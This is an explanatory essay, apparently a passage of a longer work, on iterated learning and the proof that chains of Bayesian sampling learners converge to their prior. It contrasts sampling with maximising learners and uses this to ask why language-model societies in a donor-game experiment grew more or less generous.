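# Iterated learning, convergence to the prior, and why donor-game runs diverged between language models

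## Chains of learners, priors and the question about the donor game

In iterated learning, a story, rule or habit changes as each learner picks it up from someone who learned it the same way. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Agents running on language models, the programs behind chatbots, played a donor game, in which one player may give up resources so that another receives a multiple of them. For ten generations, newcomers wrote their strategies after reading those of the richest players before them. Under the same rules, agents running on one company's model grew more generous on average, while those running on another's grew stingier.

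Selection may have driven the two societies apart. If generous players got rich in one and poor in the other, newcomers would have read the strategies of generous survivors in the first and of less generous survivors in the second. Or each society may have drifted towards the strategies its model was disposed to write anyway, with the scores having little effect. A proof dating from 2005 to 2007 gives the second explanation some support. It shows that, under stated conditions, a chain of learners ends up reflecting the learners' own dispositions, whatever it started from.

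### From Bartlett's drawings to Kirby's languages

A transmission chain is a sequence of learners in which each learns from what the previous one produced. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used such chains to study memory in work published in 1932. One participant read a text or looked at a picture and later reproduced it from memory. The next participant saw only that reproduction, and so on. The texts ranged from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that the material shrank to its gist and drifted towards what the participants already knew. English participants dropped the supernatural parts of the folk tales, which made no sense to them, or replaced them with more familiar events. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining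 Iterated Learning*, recount a chain of drawings in which an owl had become a cat after twenty copies.

Folk tales came through more accurately than anything else Bartlett tried, which he explained by saying that people already know how a story goes. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall object to the common account that he thought remembering was always inaccurate. A later study, *The serial reproduction of an urban myth*, found that over five reproductions people recalled the well-known tale of the Vanishing Hitchhiker better than "War of the Ghosts", a story from Bartlett's own research. So chains tend to distort what their members find strange and keep what they find familiar. A stable chain is therefore poor evidence of faithful copying, since the material may already have been in the form the learners would have given it.

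*Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) recounts how the linguist Simon Kirby arrived at the same design in the late 1990s and early 2000s, though he was interested in where the structure of language comes from and his learners were computer simulations. In Kirby's iterated learning model, the first learner sees some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them, and uses that hypothesis to produce new utterances. The second learner sees only these new utterances. No learner is trying to improve the language, yet it changes in a consistent direction. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reviews simulations in which languages with an arbitrary label for every meaning turned, over many generations, into compositional ones, where the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts.

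The usual explanation is a bottleneck. Each learner hears only a small sample of a large language. An arbitrary label that is missing from the sample is lost, but a learner can use the other labels to work out a missing one made of reusable parts, so structure survives. This explanation gave linguists an alternative to the older view that properties common to all languages reflect innate constraints specific to language.

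The result of a simulation holds only for the learning program it used. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) wanted a result for a broad class of learners, whatever their bias. They needed a general way to express a bias, and they took one from Bayesian statistics.

### The prior as an amount of evidence

A hypothesis, in this setting, is anything a learner might conclude from what it sees: a grammar, say, or a norm of giving. The prior is the probability that the learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data:

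P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is the hypothesis and d is the data. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a newcomer to a group considers only two norms, a generous one with prior 0.2 and a stingy one with prior 0.8. Members make a large gift nine times in ten under the generous norm and three times in ten under the stingy norm. The newcomer watches one member make one large gift. Likelihood times prior is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the generous norm and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the stingy one. The posterior probability of the generous norm is therefore 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43, which is more than double its prior, but the newcomer still considers the stingy norm more likely. A second large gift raises the probability of the generous norm to about 0.69.

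If the generous norm has a prior of 0.05 instead, the learner must see three large gifts, rather than two, before the posterior rises above one half. The prior thus determines how much evidence the learner needs to accept a hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish recommend this reading over the standard one, in which a prior is how strongly the learner believes something in advance. They also warn against treating it as an innate constraint. A prior reflects everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to reach, including experience from other domains and the limits of working memory. *Model 16*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, adds that learners may have acquired their priors from their culture. A prior is the mathematical form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit the same data.

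The Bayesian account describes the problem a learner solves and an ideal solution to it, and it doesn't require learners to calculate probabilities explicitly. Griffiths and Kalish claim only that their results apply to the extent that the actual learning process approximates that solution. Assuming that it does is a substantial assumption for people, and at least as large a one for language models.

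### Where a chain settles

If each learner sees only what the previous learner produced, the sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

Two states, the generous and the stingy norm, are enough to show how such a chain behaves. In this example, a learner with a generous teacher ends up stingy with probability 0.3, and a learner with a stingy teacher ends up generous with probability 0.1. Fidelity, the probability that a learner ends up with the same hypothesis as its teacher, is then 0.7 for the generous norm and 0.9 for the stingy one. If many such chains start with a generous teacher, 70% are generous after one learner and 52% after two. The decline slows because fewer generous chains remain that could turn stingy, and more stingy ones could turn generous. The share levels off at 25%, where as many chains turn stingy as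 turn generous. Chains that start out stingy climb to the same 25%.

That resting point is the stationary distribution, the set of probabilities that no longer changes once a chain reaches it. Griffiths and Kalish show that, with two states, the probability of a state is the rate of switching into it divided by the sum of the two switching rates, here 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3). Individual chains keep switching between the norms, but the proportion of chains in each norm stays constant.

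The ratio of the two rates fixes where the chains settle, but their size fixes how soon. If both switching rates are ten times smaller, at 0.03 and 0.01, the stationary distribution is the same and the approach to it is far slower:

| Learners so far | Generous start, rates 0.3 and 0.1 | Stingy start, rates 0.3 and 0.1 | Generous start, rates 0.03 and 0.01 | Stingy start, rates 0.03 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
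| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 97% | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 16% | 94% | 2% |
| 5 | 31% | 23% | 86% | 5% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 8% |

The donor-game runs lasted ten generations. That is long enough for the starting norm to stop affecting a chain if learners often switch away from their teacher's norm, but far too short if they rarely do. If both switching rates are zero, the first teacher's norm lasts forever, and the stationary distribution can't be used to predict where a given chain will end.

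### Selection, drift and mutation bias

Unlike a single line of learners, a society in the donor game has twelve players, and the richer half survive each generation. The share of players who hold a given norm can change for quite different reasons.

Selection is any rule by which success decides who survives or who is learned from. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) takes an example from a historical study of violins. The sound holes of violins and their ancestors changed from simple circles in the tenth century to the modern f-shape in the eighteenth, with large gains in sound. The changes between generations of makers were so small that imperfect workmanship could explain them. Makers then copied the instruments that happened to sound better, without needing to know why the f-shape worked.

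A population can also change by chance, which is called drift. In *Model 1*, from the same tutorial, each of 100 agents copies a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and over 200 generations one of two equally good traits often dies out. With 10,000 agents this rarely happens. Drift has no consistent direction, but it can change the strategies in a group of twelve a great deal.

Mutation bias is the tendency of new learners to change what they inherit in a consistent direction, apart from any selection. *Model 2* simulates this with a trait that no agent has at the start. In each generation, every agent without the trait has a 5% chance of switching to it, and none switch back. The trait reaches practically everyone by about generation 100, without success playing any part. At that rate, about 40% of the population would have it after ten generations. Population size barely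 affects the speed, because each agent changes independently. As a human example, Mesoudi cites laboratory work in which descriptions of accidental cuts turned, in the retelling, into stories of blood-letting as a treatment.

Selection and mutation bias can produce the same trend. Mesoudi simulated a population whose members each hold a trait with a value between 0 and 100, starting near 10. In one version, newcomers sometimes copied the highest value, and their copying errors were random. In another, they copied anyone, but their errors tended to raise the value. The trait rose to the top of its range in both versions. Mesoudi therefore criticizes a study that took the spread of regular past-tense verbs as evidence of selection. The same criticism applies to claims of mutation bias. Portraits in which the sitter looks straight at the viewer became more common over time, and a researcher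 attributed this to painters transforming what they had learned, though painters may equally have preferred to copy such portraits.

Comparing runs with and without selection separates its effect from that of mutation bias. *Model 1* makes the general point that nobody can recognise selection without a random baseline. For a game with survivors, the natural baseline is a neutral control, a run with the same copying and mutation but with survivors chosen at random. Any consistent trend across many such runs would have to come from mutation bias, since selection is absent and drift has no direction.

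### Language models as learners

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, then at 0.8, the setting Vallinder and Hughes used, their probabilities are about 65%, 28% and 7%. This randomness is why a dozen agents with the same model and nearly the same instructions wrote different strategies in the first generation.

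Each agent in the game was a model plus a prompt describing its situation. The models were not trained between generations. New players inherited only text, which consisted of the survivors' strategies and final scores, along with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." Some change at every step was therefore part of the design.

Vallinder and Hughes use "base model" for the model that all the agents in a run share. Here it means the model as released to users, after its full training. Engineers often reserve the term for the product of the first stage of training, before a company turns the model into an assistant. A model lineage is the succession of generations in one run, all using the same base model.

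In Bayesian terms, a strategy is the hypothesis and the survivors' advice is the data. The prior corresponds to how much generous advice a model needs before it writes a generous strategy of its own. It reflects both everything the company did in training and the wording of the prompt, which gave each agent the goal of ending with as many units as possible, so a different prompt might well give the same model a different prior.

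The question about the donor game is then how much of the gap between the models would remain if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes considered mutation bias as one of several explanations. They thought their results fitted it, but called that evidence anecdotal and left a rigorous test to future work. Even if a test clearly favored selection, the models' dispositions would still matter. Whether generosity benefits a player depends on how the other players treat stingy ones, and in these runs the other players all used the same model.

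## The proof of 2005 to 2007 that chains of Bayesian learners converge to their prior

Before 2005, the bottleneck was the usual explanation of what survives in a chain of learners. Selection could not explain the changes in the simulations of *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001), because the agents were not under selection and gained nothing by communicating well.

Smith, Kirby and Henry Brighton tested the bottleneck in 2003, using small neural networks that learned labels for objects. They first ran the simulation 1,000 times without a bottleneck, so that every learner saw the complete language. Most languages started with arbitrary labels and still had them at the end. In another 1,000 runs, each learner saw labels for only 40% of the objects, and languages built from reusable parts became common. The researchers concluded that structured language emerges only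 when learners have to learn from incomplete data.

A sceptic could object that the learning programs favoured structured languages from the start and the chain merely brought this preference out. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, takes this seriously. The programs differed widely, and it was far from clear what preferences many of them had.

In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Griffiths and Kalish (2005) expressed the preference as a prior. They proved that for one broad class of learners, the prior alone determines where the chain ends, regardless of how much data each learner sees. Their 2007 paper gives the fuller version.

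### From one learner to the next

The proof is about sampling learners, which pick each hypothesis with its posterior probability. A learner that assigns a norm a posterior probability of 63% adopts it 63% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish defend this assumption by citing experiments in which people's choices match probabilities in the same way.

Take two norms again, with new numbers. The generous norm has a prior of 0.3 and the stingy norm a prior of 0.7. A member makes a large gift with probability 0.8 under the generous norm and 0.2 under the stingy one, and otherwise makes a small gift. Each learner sees a single gift from its teacher and applies Bayes' rule:

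| Gift seen | Probability of this gift, averaged over the prior | Posterior of the generous norm | Posterior of the stingy norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632 | 0.368 |
| Small | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 | 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.097 | 0.903 |

What matters for the chain is how often a teacher with one norm produces a pupil with another. Griffiths and Kalish write q_ij for the probability that a learner picks hypothesis i after seeing data from a teacher who holds hypothesis j:

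q_ij = Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d | j)

Σ_d means the sum over all the data the teacher might produce, which here are only a large gift and a small one. A generous teacher yields a generous pupil with probability 0.632 × 0.8 + 0.097 × 0.2, or 0.525, which is the fidelity of the generous norm. A stingy teacher yields a generous pupil with probability 0.632 × 0.2 + 0.097 × 0.8, or 0.204. A generous teacher thus passes on the norm only slightly more than half the time, even though it gives the large gift, which is evidence of generosity, four times out of five.

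Suppose many such chains all start with a generous teacher. After one learner, 52.5% of them are generous. After two, the share is 0.525 × 0.525 + 0.475 × 0.204, or 37.2%, and after three it is 32.3%, approaching 30% as the chains continue. Chains that start with a stingy teacher approach the same figure from below, with shares of 20.4%, 26.9% and 29.0%. That figure is the prior probability of the generous norm, and the proof shows that the share would converge to the prior with any other numbers too.

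### The derivation

In symbols, a distribution θ over hypotheses is stationary if

θ_i = Σ_j q_ij × θ_j

Griffiths and Kalish put the prior in the place of θ and check that the prior comes out again. Suppose, then, that teachers hold each hypothesis j with probability P(j). The probability that a pupil ends up with hypothesis i is

Σ_j Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d | j) × P(j)

The pupil sees only the data, so P(i | d) does not depend on the teacher's hypothesis j. It can therefore move outside the sum over teachers:

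= Σ_d P(i | d) × [Σ_j P(d | j) × P(j)]

The bracket is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which is the P(d) of Bayes' rule:

= Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d)

Because the learner samples from its posterior, Bayes' rule gives the value of P(i | d):

= Σ_d [P(d | i) × P(i) / P(d)] × P(d)

The two P(d) terms cancel. P(i) is the same for all data and can move outside the sum:

= P(i) × Σ_d P(d | i)

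A learner with hypothesis i is certain to produce some data or other, so the remaining sum is 1, and the result is P(i).

In the example, if 30% of teachers are generous, pupils see a large gift with probability 0.38 and a small one with probability 0.62. The probability of a generous pupil is then 0.632 × 0.38 + 0.097 × 0.62, which is 0.24 + 0.06, or 0.30. The cancellation works because the P(d) that the pupil divides by is also the actual probability of the data.

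These lines prove that a chain which has reached the prior stays there. By a standard theorem about Markov chains, the chain also converges to the prior from any starting point if it is ergodic. A finite chain is ergodic if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not run in a fixed cycle.

Chazelle and Wang write out the transition probability with the posterior already substituted, and in that form it is easier to see why the data have no influence on the end:

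q_ij = P(i) × Σ_d P(d | i) × P(d | j) / P(d)

Swapping i and j doesn't change the sum. It measures how much the data produced under the two norms overlap, and in the example it is 0.679. So the probability of switching is 0.3 × 0.679 from stingy to generous and 0.7 × 0.679 from generous to stingy. If the gifts were less informative, the sum would be larger and both probabilities would rise by the same factor, so their ratio, which determines the resting point, would still be 0.3 to 0.7.

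Griffiths and Kalish also give an informal reason. The first learner's data are used only once, while the prior affects every step.

### The gifts, and a link to statistics

Griffiths and Kalish also prove a result about the data, because an observer usually sees what people do rather than the norms they hold. Summing over hypotheses instead of data makes the sequence of data a Markov chain too, and the same kind of cancellation shows that its stationary distribution is P(d), the distribution of data produced by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then generating data from it. In the example, large gifts settle at 38% of all gifts although only 30% of learners are generous, because stingy members sometimes make large gifts too. The average gift in a society therefore doesn't directly measure how many members hold a generous norm. The result also covers learners who average their predictions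 over all hypotheses instead of settling on one.

Both results follow from a correspondence with Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to sample from distributions that are hard to compute directly. A Gibbs sampler for two unknown quantities starts from arbitrary values. It draws the first quantity given the current value of the second, then the second given the new value of the first, and repeats. After enough rounds, the pairs it produces follow the joint distribution.

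A chain of learners does the same with hypotheses and data. A learner draws a hypothesis given the data, and then draws new data given the hypothesis. The joint distribution is P(d | h) × P(h), which in the example gives four combinations:

| | Large gift | Small gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous norm | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Stingy norm | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The row totals are the prior, and the column totals are the long-run frequencies of the gifts.

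If the final members of a chain amount to draws from the prior, an experimenter can run a chain to find out what the prior is. Griffiths and Kalish proposed this for people in 2005. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the idea to language models, but acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

### How fast the starting norm fades

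With two norms, the distance between the current share and the resting point shrinks by the same factor at every step. That factor is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, and it equals 1 minus the two switching probabilities. In the example it is 1 − 0.204 − 0.475, or 0.32. Chains that start out generous are 70 percentage points from the prior at first, 22 points after one learner, 7 after two and 2 after three. The influence of the starting norm disappears almost at once if the second eigenvalue is near 0, and hardly fades from one learner to the next if it is near 1.

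Showing each learner more gifts moves the second eigenvalue towards 1. Applying the formula to the same two norms gives these figures:

| Gifts each learner sees | Fidelity of the generous norm | Second eigenvalue | Generous after ten learners, generous start | Generous after ten learners, stingy start | Generous in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.32 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.64 | 31% | 30% | 30% |
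| 5 | 0.856 | 0.79 | 37% | 27% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.962 | 0.95 | 70% | 13% | 30% |

With ten gifts per learner, a chain of ten learners still depends mostly on how it began. Teaching has only delayed convergence to the prior, but someone who compared chains with generous and stingy starts at that point might conclude that teaching had prevented it.

Griffiths and Kalish used a toy version of the language simulations to check the point about data. Their learners could choose among 260 languages for four meanings. In 4 of these, the parts of a word matched the parts of its meaning, and in the other 256, any word could go with any meaning. When the 4 structured languages shared half of the prior, they appeared about half the time, whether each learner saw one, three or ten examples. With ten examples, though, a single structured language could dominate for hundreds of generations. When the 4 languages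 shared only 1% of the prior, they became rare.

A bottleneck thus doesn't change where a chain of sampling learners ends, but it does affect how long a language lasts once a chain has adopted it. Each structured language was more stable than the average unstructured one when its prior was higher, and a tighter bottleneck increased that advantage. Griffiths and Kalish thought the earlier programs probably contained an unstated prior in favour of structure. That fits the view of Kirby's sceptic, but a bottleneck can still affect where a chain ends if learners always pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling.

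A norm with many parts takes longer to disappear from a chain of learners. Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2009), in *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, studied languages defined by n yes-or-no settings, all equally likely under the prior. Each learner gets enough evidence to fix every setting except one, picked at random, and draws that one from the prior. Once every setting has been drawn from the prior at least once, nothing of the original language is left. The number of generations this takes grows in proportion to n log n, just like the number of cereal boxes needed to collect n different coupons when each box contains one at random.

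Suppose a norm of giving has ten such parts, among them whether to reward a good reputation and whether to give less to the stingy. On average, it takes about 29 learners for every part to have come from the prior at least once. After ten learners, about 35% of the parts have passed down untouched from the first teacher, or about 3% if each learner has to guess three parts rather than one. In *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor* (2014), the same researchers relaxed some of the simplifying assumptions, and convergence generally took longer.

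These results all assume that every learner sees the same amount of data. Chazelle and Wang show that the first hypothesis can last indefinitely, even if the prior makes it unlikely, if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. The amount only needs to grow with the logarithm of the generation number, because the chance that a learner switches hypotheses falls exponentially with the amount of data. For the two norms here, their formula gives about 47 gifts for the first learner, 72 for the tenth and 98 for the hundredth. Each learner, however late in the chain, then has at least a 90% chance of holding the original generous norm.

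### Many chains, one chain and the missing payoff

Each chain keeps switching between states, and only the share of many chains in a given state converges. People often misread the theorem to mean that a chain settles on whatever its members find most plausible. With one gift per learner, a spell of generosity lasts 2.1 learners on average and a spell of stinginess 4.9. The 30% is also the fraction of learners in a single chain who are generous over a very long time.

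*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of calculation. A researcher can simulate individual agents, each of whom holds one belief, or can list the share of agents who hold each belief and multiply that list by a table of transition probabilities once per generation. In the second calculation, the shares approach a limit smoothly, though individual chains may look nothing like this.

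*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) words the result more loosely, stating that the chain of the learners' posteriors converges to the prior. In the example, a learner's posterior for the generous norm is either 0.632 or 0.097 in every generation. Only its average over many chains approaches the prior of 0.30.

Chazelle and Wang illustrate the theorem with Quenya, a language invented by J.R.R. Tolkien. In their example, English speakers teach Quenya to one another in a chain until it vanishes and they are teaching each other English. This follows from the theorem if the learners' prior is almost entirely on English. A norm with a prior of 0.3, however, repeatedly disappears from a chain and returns.

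A few runs can give a misleading estimate of the prior. If five independent chains have all reached the stationary distribution of the example, there is a 17% chance that none is generous when observed. An experimenter who saw five stingy societies might well infer that the learners had no leaning towards generosity, even though their prior probability of generosity was 0.3.

The derivation uses only the prior and the probability of the data under each hypothesis, not payoffs. Even if the generous norm made everyone rich and the stingy norm left everyone poor, the share of generous learners would still tend to 30%, unless wealth affected the prior, the gifts or the choice of teacher.

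The result also doesn't depend on what is true. Someone who keeps observing the world gathers evidence that eventually outweighs almost any prior, but learners in a chain observe only their teachers. Even if the first learner had excellent grounds for its belief, later learners receive no further evidence about the world, and what they do receive has passed through every learner in between.

In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish expected anything that people transmit by iterated learning, including social norms, to end up tailored to people's inductive biases. For norms, this goes further than the proof, because norms have consequences for those who follow them, and people may copy the successful. In 2005, they had written that other selective pressures were probably at work even on language. The theorem is better read as the mathematical counterpart of a neutral control, in which no selection acts.

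### What the proof assumes

The result holds exactly only under these conditions:

1. All learners have the same prior and produce data in the same way. This is easier to believe of agents that run on one language model than of people.
2. Each learner has one teacher and no other source of evidence. Griffiths and Kalish show that a single line of learners is not essential. In a very large population where each learner has one randomly chosen teacher, the share of people with each hypothesis converges to the prior, provided that everyone is equally fit.
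3. Learners know how likely each kind of data is under each hypothesis.
4. Learners sample from their posterior. In the example, learners who always picked the likelier norm would end up generous half the time rather than 30% of the time.
5. The chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, so there is no norm, or closed group of norms, that it can never leave.

The third condition fails if, for example, learners expect generous members to make large gifts 80% of the time, but these members do so only 60% of the time, perhaps because they misjudge what counts as large. A generous teacher then yields a generous pupil with probability 0.418 instead of 0.525. Nothing changes for stingy teachers, so the long-run share of generous learners falls to 26%. This happens because the P(d) that learners divide by no longer matches the frequency of the data, so the two terms no longer cancel. Language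 model agents may likewise play differently from the strategies they state.

### Norms that a chain can never leave

The fifth condition fails completely if generous members always make large gifts and stingy members never do. A pupil can then identify the teacher's norm with certainty from one gift, so no pupil ever switches. Both norms are therefore absorbing, and the second eigenvalue is exactly 1. The prior is still a stationary distribution, but so is every other mixture of the two norms. If 90% of chains start generous, 90% remain generous forever, and the priors of 0.3 and 0.7 have no effect.

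For other kinds of learners, chains can also enter an absorbing norm from another norm. For example, there could be a third, wavering norm alongside generous and stingy norms that are both absorbing. At each step, a wavering teacher's pupil becomes generous with probability 0.1, becomes stingy with probability 0.3 and stays wavering with probability 0.6. Chains that start out wavering eventually end up generous in 25% of cases and stingy in 75%, while chains that start out generous or stingy stay that way. The distribution of final norms therefore depends on the starting norm.

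The proof's sampling learners can't behave like this if every norm has some prior probability. The sum in Chazelle and Wang's formula is the same in both directions, so if a chain can move from one norm to another, it can also move back. For these learners, norms divide into groups whose members can produce some of the same data. The chain never leaves the group that contains its starting norm, and the prior determines how often each norm in that group appears.

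The 2003 simulations may have been a case of this kind. When every learner saw the complete language, most arbitrary languages were perfectly stable, and the final language depended on the initial one. Griffiths and Kalish noted in 2005 that many earlier researchers had stopped their simulations once the language reached a steady state, but a chain that can get from any language to any other should never reach one.

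The theorem holds again if the norms overlap even slightly. If generous members make a small gift one time in a hundred, and stingy members make a large gift equally rarely, the long-run share of generous chains is again 30%. Convergence is slow, however. Of the chains that start out generous, 73% are still generous after ten learners, and 31% after about a hundred.

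## Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis, and the first chains of people, 2007 to 2009

The proof created a problem for researchers who simulated language. If chains of learners always end up reflecting the prior, then passing a language down only brings out what the learners were already disposed to believe, and culture adds nothing of its own. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths called this startling in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a 2006 conference paper, because it left the effect of the bottleneck in the earlier simulations unexplained.

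In *Simulating Language 8*, a lecture for students in Edinburgh, Kirby explains that if convergence to the prior held for all learners, the properties that languages share would directly reflect what is innate. A strong universal would then be evidence of a strong innate constraint, the view that the simulations had seemed to undermine.

The three researchers questioned what the proof assumes a learner does with its posterior, not the mathematics. The proof assumes that learners sample from the posterior, but a maximising learner always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. A good argument for maximising is that no other rule gives a learner a better chance of matching its teacher. With the proof's generous and stingy norms, one gift per learner, and teachers who hold each norm with its prior probability, sampling learners match their teachers 71% of the time and maximising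 learners 80%.

Many of the older simulations had, in effect, used maximising learners. Griffiths and Kalish point out that a program that looks for the shortest description of its data is also picking the likeliest hypothesis, and that one can interpret the usual training of neural networks the same way. So the bottleneck could have affected those simulations without contradicting the theorem.

### The two norms with maximising learners

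In the proof's example, the generous norm has a prior of 0.3, and members make a large gift with probability 0.8 under that norm and 0.2 under the stingy one. One large gift makes the generous norm the likelier of the two, so a maximising learner always becomes generous after a large gift and stingy after a small one. A generous teacher therefore has a generous pupil with probability 0.8, and a stingy teacher has a generous pupil with probability 0.2. The probability of switching norms is 0.2 in both directions, so half of the learners are generous in the long run.

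If each learner sees two gifts, two large ones raise the posterior probability of the generous norm to 0.87. One large and one small gift are equally likely under both norms, so the learner keeps its prior and picks the stingy norm. Only two large gifts therefore make a learner generous. Generous teachers give two large gifts with probability 0.64, and stingy teachers with probability 0.04. Learners therefore switch from generous to stingy with probability 0.36 and from stingy to generous with probability 0.04, which makes the long-run share of generous learners 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%.

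When the generous norm has a prior probability of 0.1 and each pupil sees one gift, even a large gift raises that probability to only 0.31. Every pupil therefore picks the stingy norm whatever it sees, so generosity disappears after the first teacher and never returns.

The same calculation for other priors gives these long-run shares of generous learners:

| Prior of the generous norm | Sampling learners, any number of gifts | Maximising, one gift | Maximising, two gifts | Maximising, three gifts |
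|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.49 | 49% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The prior can have almost no effect on the outcome. With one gift, every prior between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to 50%, because a single gift is then enough to decide which hypothesis the learner picks. A small change in the prior can also have a large effect. With two gifts, priors of 0.1 and 0.49 lead to the same outcome, 10%, but a prior of 0.51 leads to 90%. Two societies of maximising learners could therefore end up far apart without any selection, even if their members' dispositions were nearly identical.

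The jumps between odd and even numbers of gifts come from ties, which are impossible with an odd number such as three. More generally, the outcome depends on how often the evidence leaves a learner undecided. An undecided learner that samples chooses each hypothesis in proportion to its prior, whereas one that maximises always chooses the hypothesis its prior favours, even if only slightly. When ties are possible, seeing more gifts makes them rarer and weakens this effect. For example, with a prior of 0.3, the share of generous learners is 10% with two gifts and 16% with ten.

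Griffiths and Kalish analysed two languages that may partly agree, so some of what a teacher says doesn't help a learner tell them apart. If the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time and one language has a prior of 0.6, sampling learners end up speaking that language 60% of the time. By their formula, maximising learners end up speaking it 95% of the time, and the figure is the same for any prior from just above 0.5 to just below 0.95.

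They also show that a chain of maximising learners carries out a random version of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Statisticians use EM when some data are missing, and it alternates between filling in those data and choosing the best hypothesis. This result suggests that such chains should spend most of their time near the hypothesis with the highest prior, but it is only a rough guide, as the 50% in the table shows.

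### How a slight preference for regularity takes over

Two norms are too few to show how strong the effect can get. Dowman and colleagues considered languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as verbs can be grouped by how they form the past tense. A language is fully regular if all four meanings are in one class. Each learner sees a few randomly chosen meanings with their classes, and the teacher gets the class wrong 5% of the time.

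The prior favours regularity only a little. Any one of the 4 fully regular languages is 1.7 times as probable as any one of the 24 languages in which every meaning has its own class. Multiplying the published probability of a single language by the number of languages of its type gives these shares:

| Type of language | Number of languages | Prior, and long-run share with sampling | Maximising, ten examples | Maximising, six examples | Maximising, three examples |
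|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four meanings in one class | 4 | 2% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| Three in one class, one in another | 48 | 21% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| Two in one class, two in another | 36 | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Two in one class, the others each in their own | 144 | 53% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Every meaning in its own class | 24 | 8% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |

Sampling learners would speak a fully regular language about one time in 43, while maximising learners with three examples do so five times out of six. Three examples can't cover all four meanings, so several languages fit them equally well. The maximising learner assigns any unseen meaning to whichever class makes the language most regular, and the next learner takes that guess as evidence.

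In Kirby's lecture, chains of maximising learners produced the same distribution of languages whether their preference for regularity was strong or weak. By the paper's formula, a fully regular language was 24 times as probable as a fully irregular one under the strong prior, but only 1.16 times as probable under the weak one. The strength made no difference because one example on which two languages disagree favours the right one by 57 to 1, so neither prior could outweigh an example, and both broke ties in the same direction. The prior does have to include some preference, since Dowman and colleagues found no clear preference for any language in the outcome when the prior was completely flat.

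The amount of evidence can also vary within a language. In a version with eight meanings, some of which came up more often than others, irregular forms survived mainly among the frequent meanings, because learners saw those often enough to pick up the exceptions. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses. If its learners pick the likeliest hypothesis, a norm of giving might also keep an odd rule for everyday situations but lose one for rare situations.

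The journal version, *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), concluded that natural selection may be unable to act on the strength of an innate bias if weak and strong biases lead to the same languages. It also concluded that cultural transmission can produce apparent adaptations without natural selection. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* therefore warns against inferring a strong constraint on learners from a property that nearly every language shares. The same caution applies to a society in which nearly everyone gives generously.

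This answers the objection that culture has no effect, but only for learners that maximise. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths also considered intermediate learners, which raise their posterior to some power before choosing from it. A power of 1 is sampling, and very high powers approach maximising. For the generous norm with a prior of 0.3 and two gifts, squaring the posterior reduces the norm's long-run share from 30% to 22%, compared with 10% for maximising learners. A language model's temperature setting has a similar effect on its choice of tokens, though whether the model samples or maximises over whole strategies is a separate question.

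### Chains of people learning lines

Kalish, Griffiths and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky published a test on people in 2007. They chose a task for which earlier experiments had established what people expect. When people learn how one quantity depends on another, they tend to assume at first that the two rise together in a straight line, and they learn such relations fastest.

On each trial, a computer showed a horizontal bar, and the participant used a slider to set the height of a vertical one. In the 50 training trials, another bar then showed the correct height. In the next 50 trials, the test, participants got no feedback, and half of the widths were new. Each person's test answers became the correct heights in the next person's training, though the participants didn't know this.

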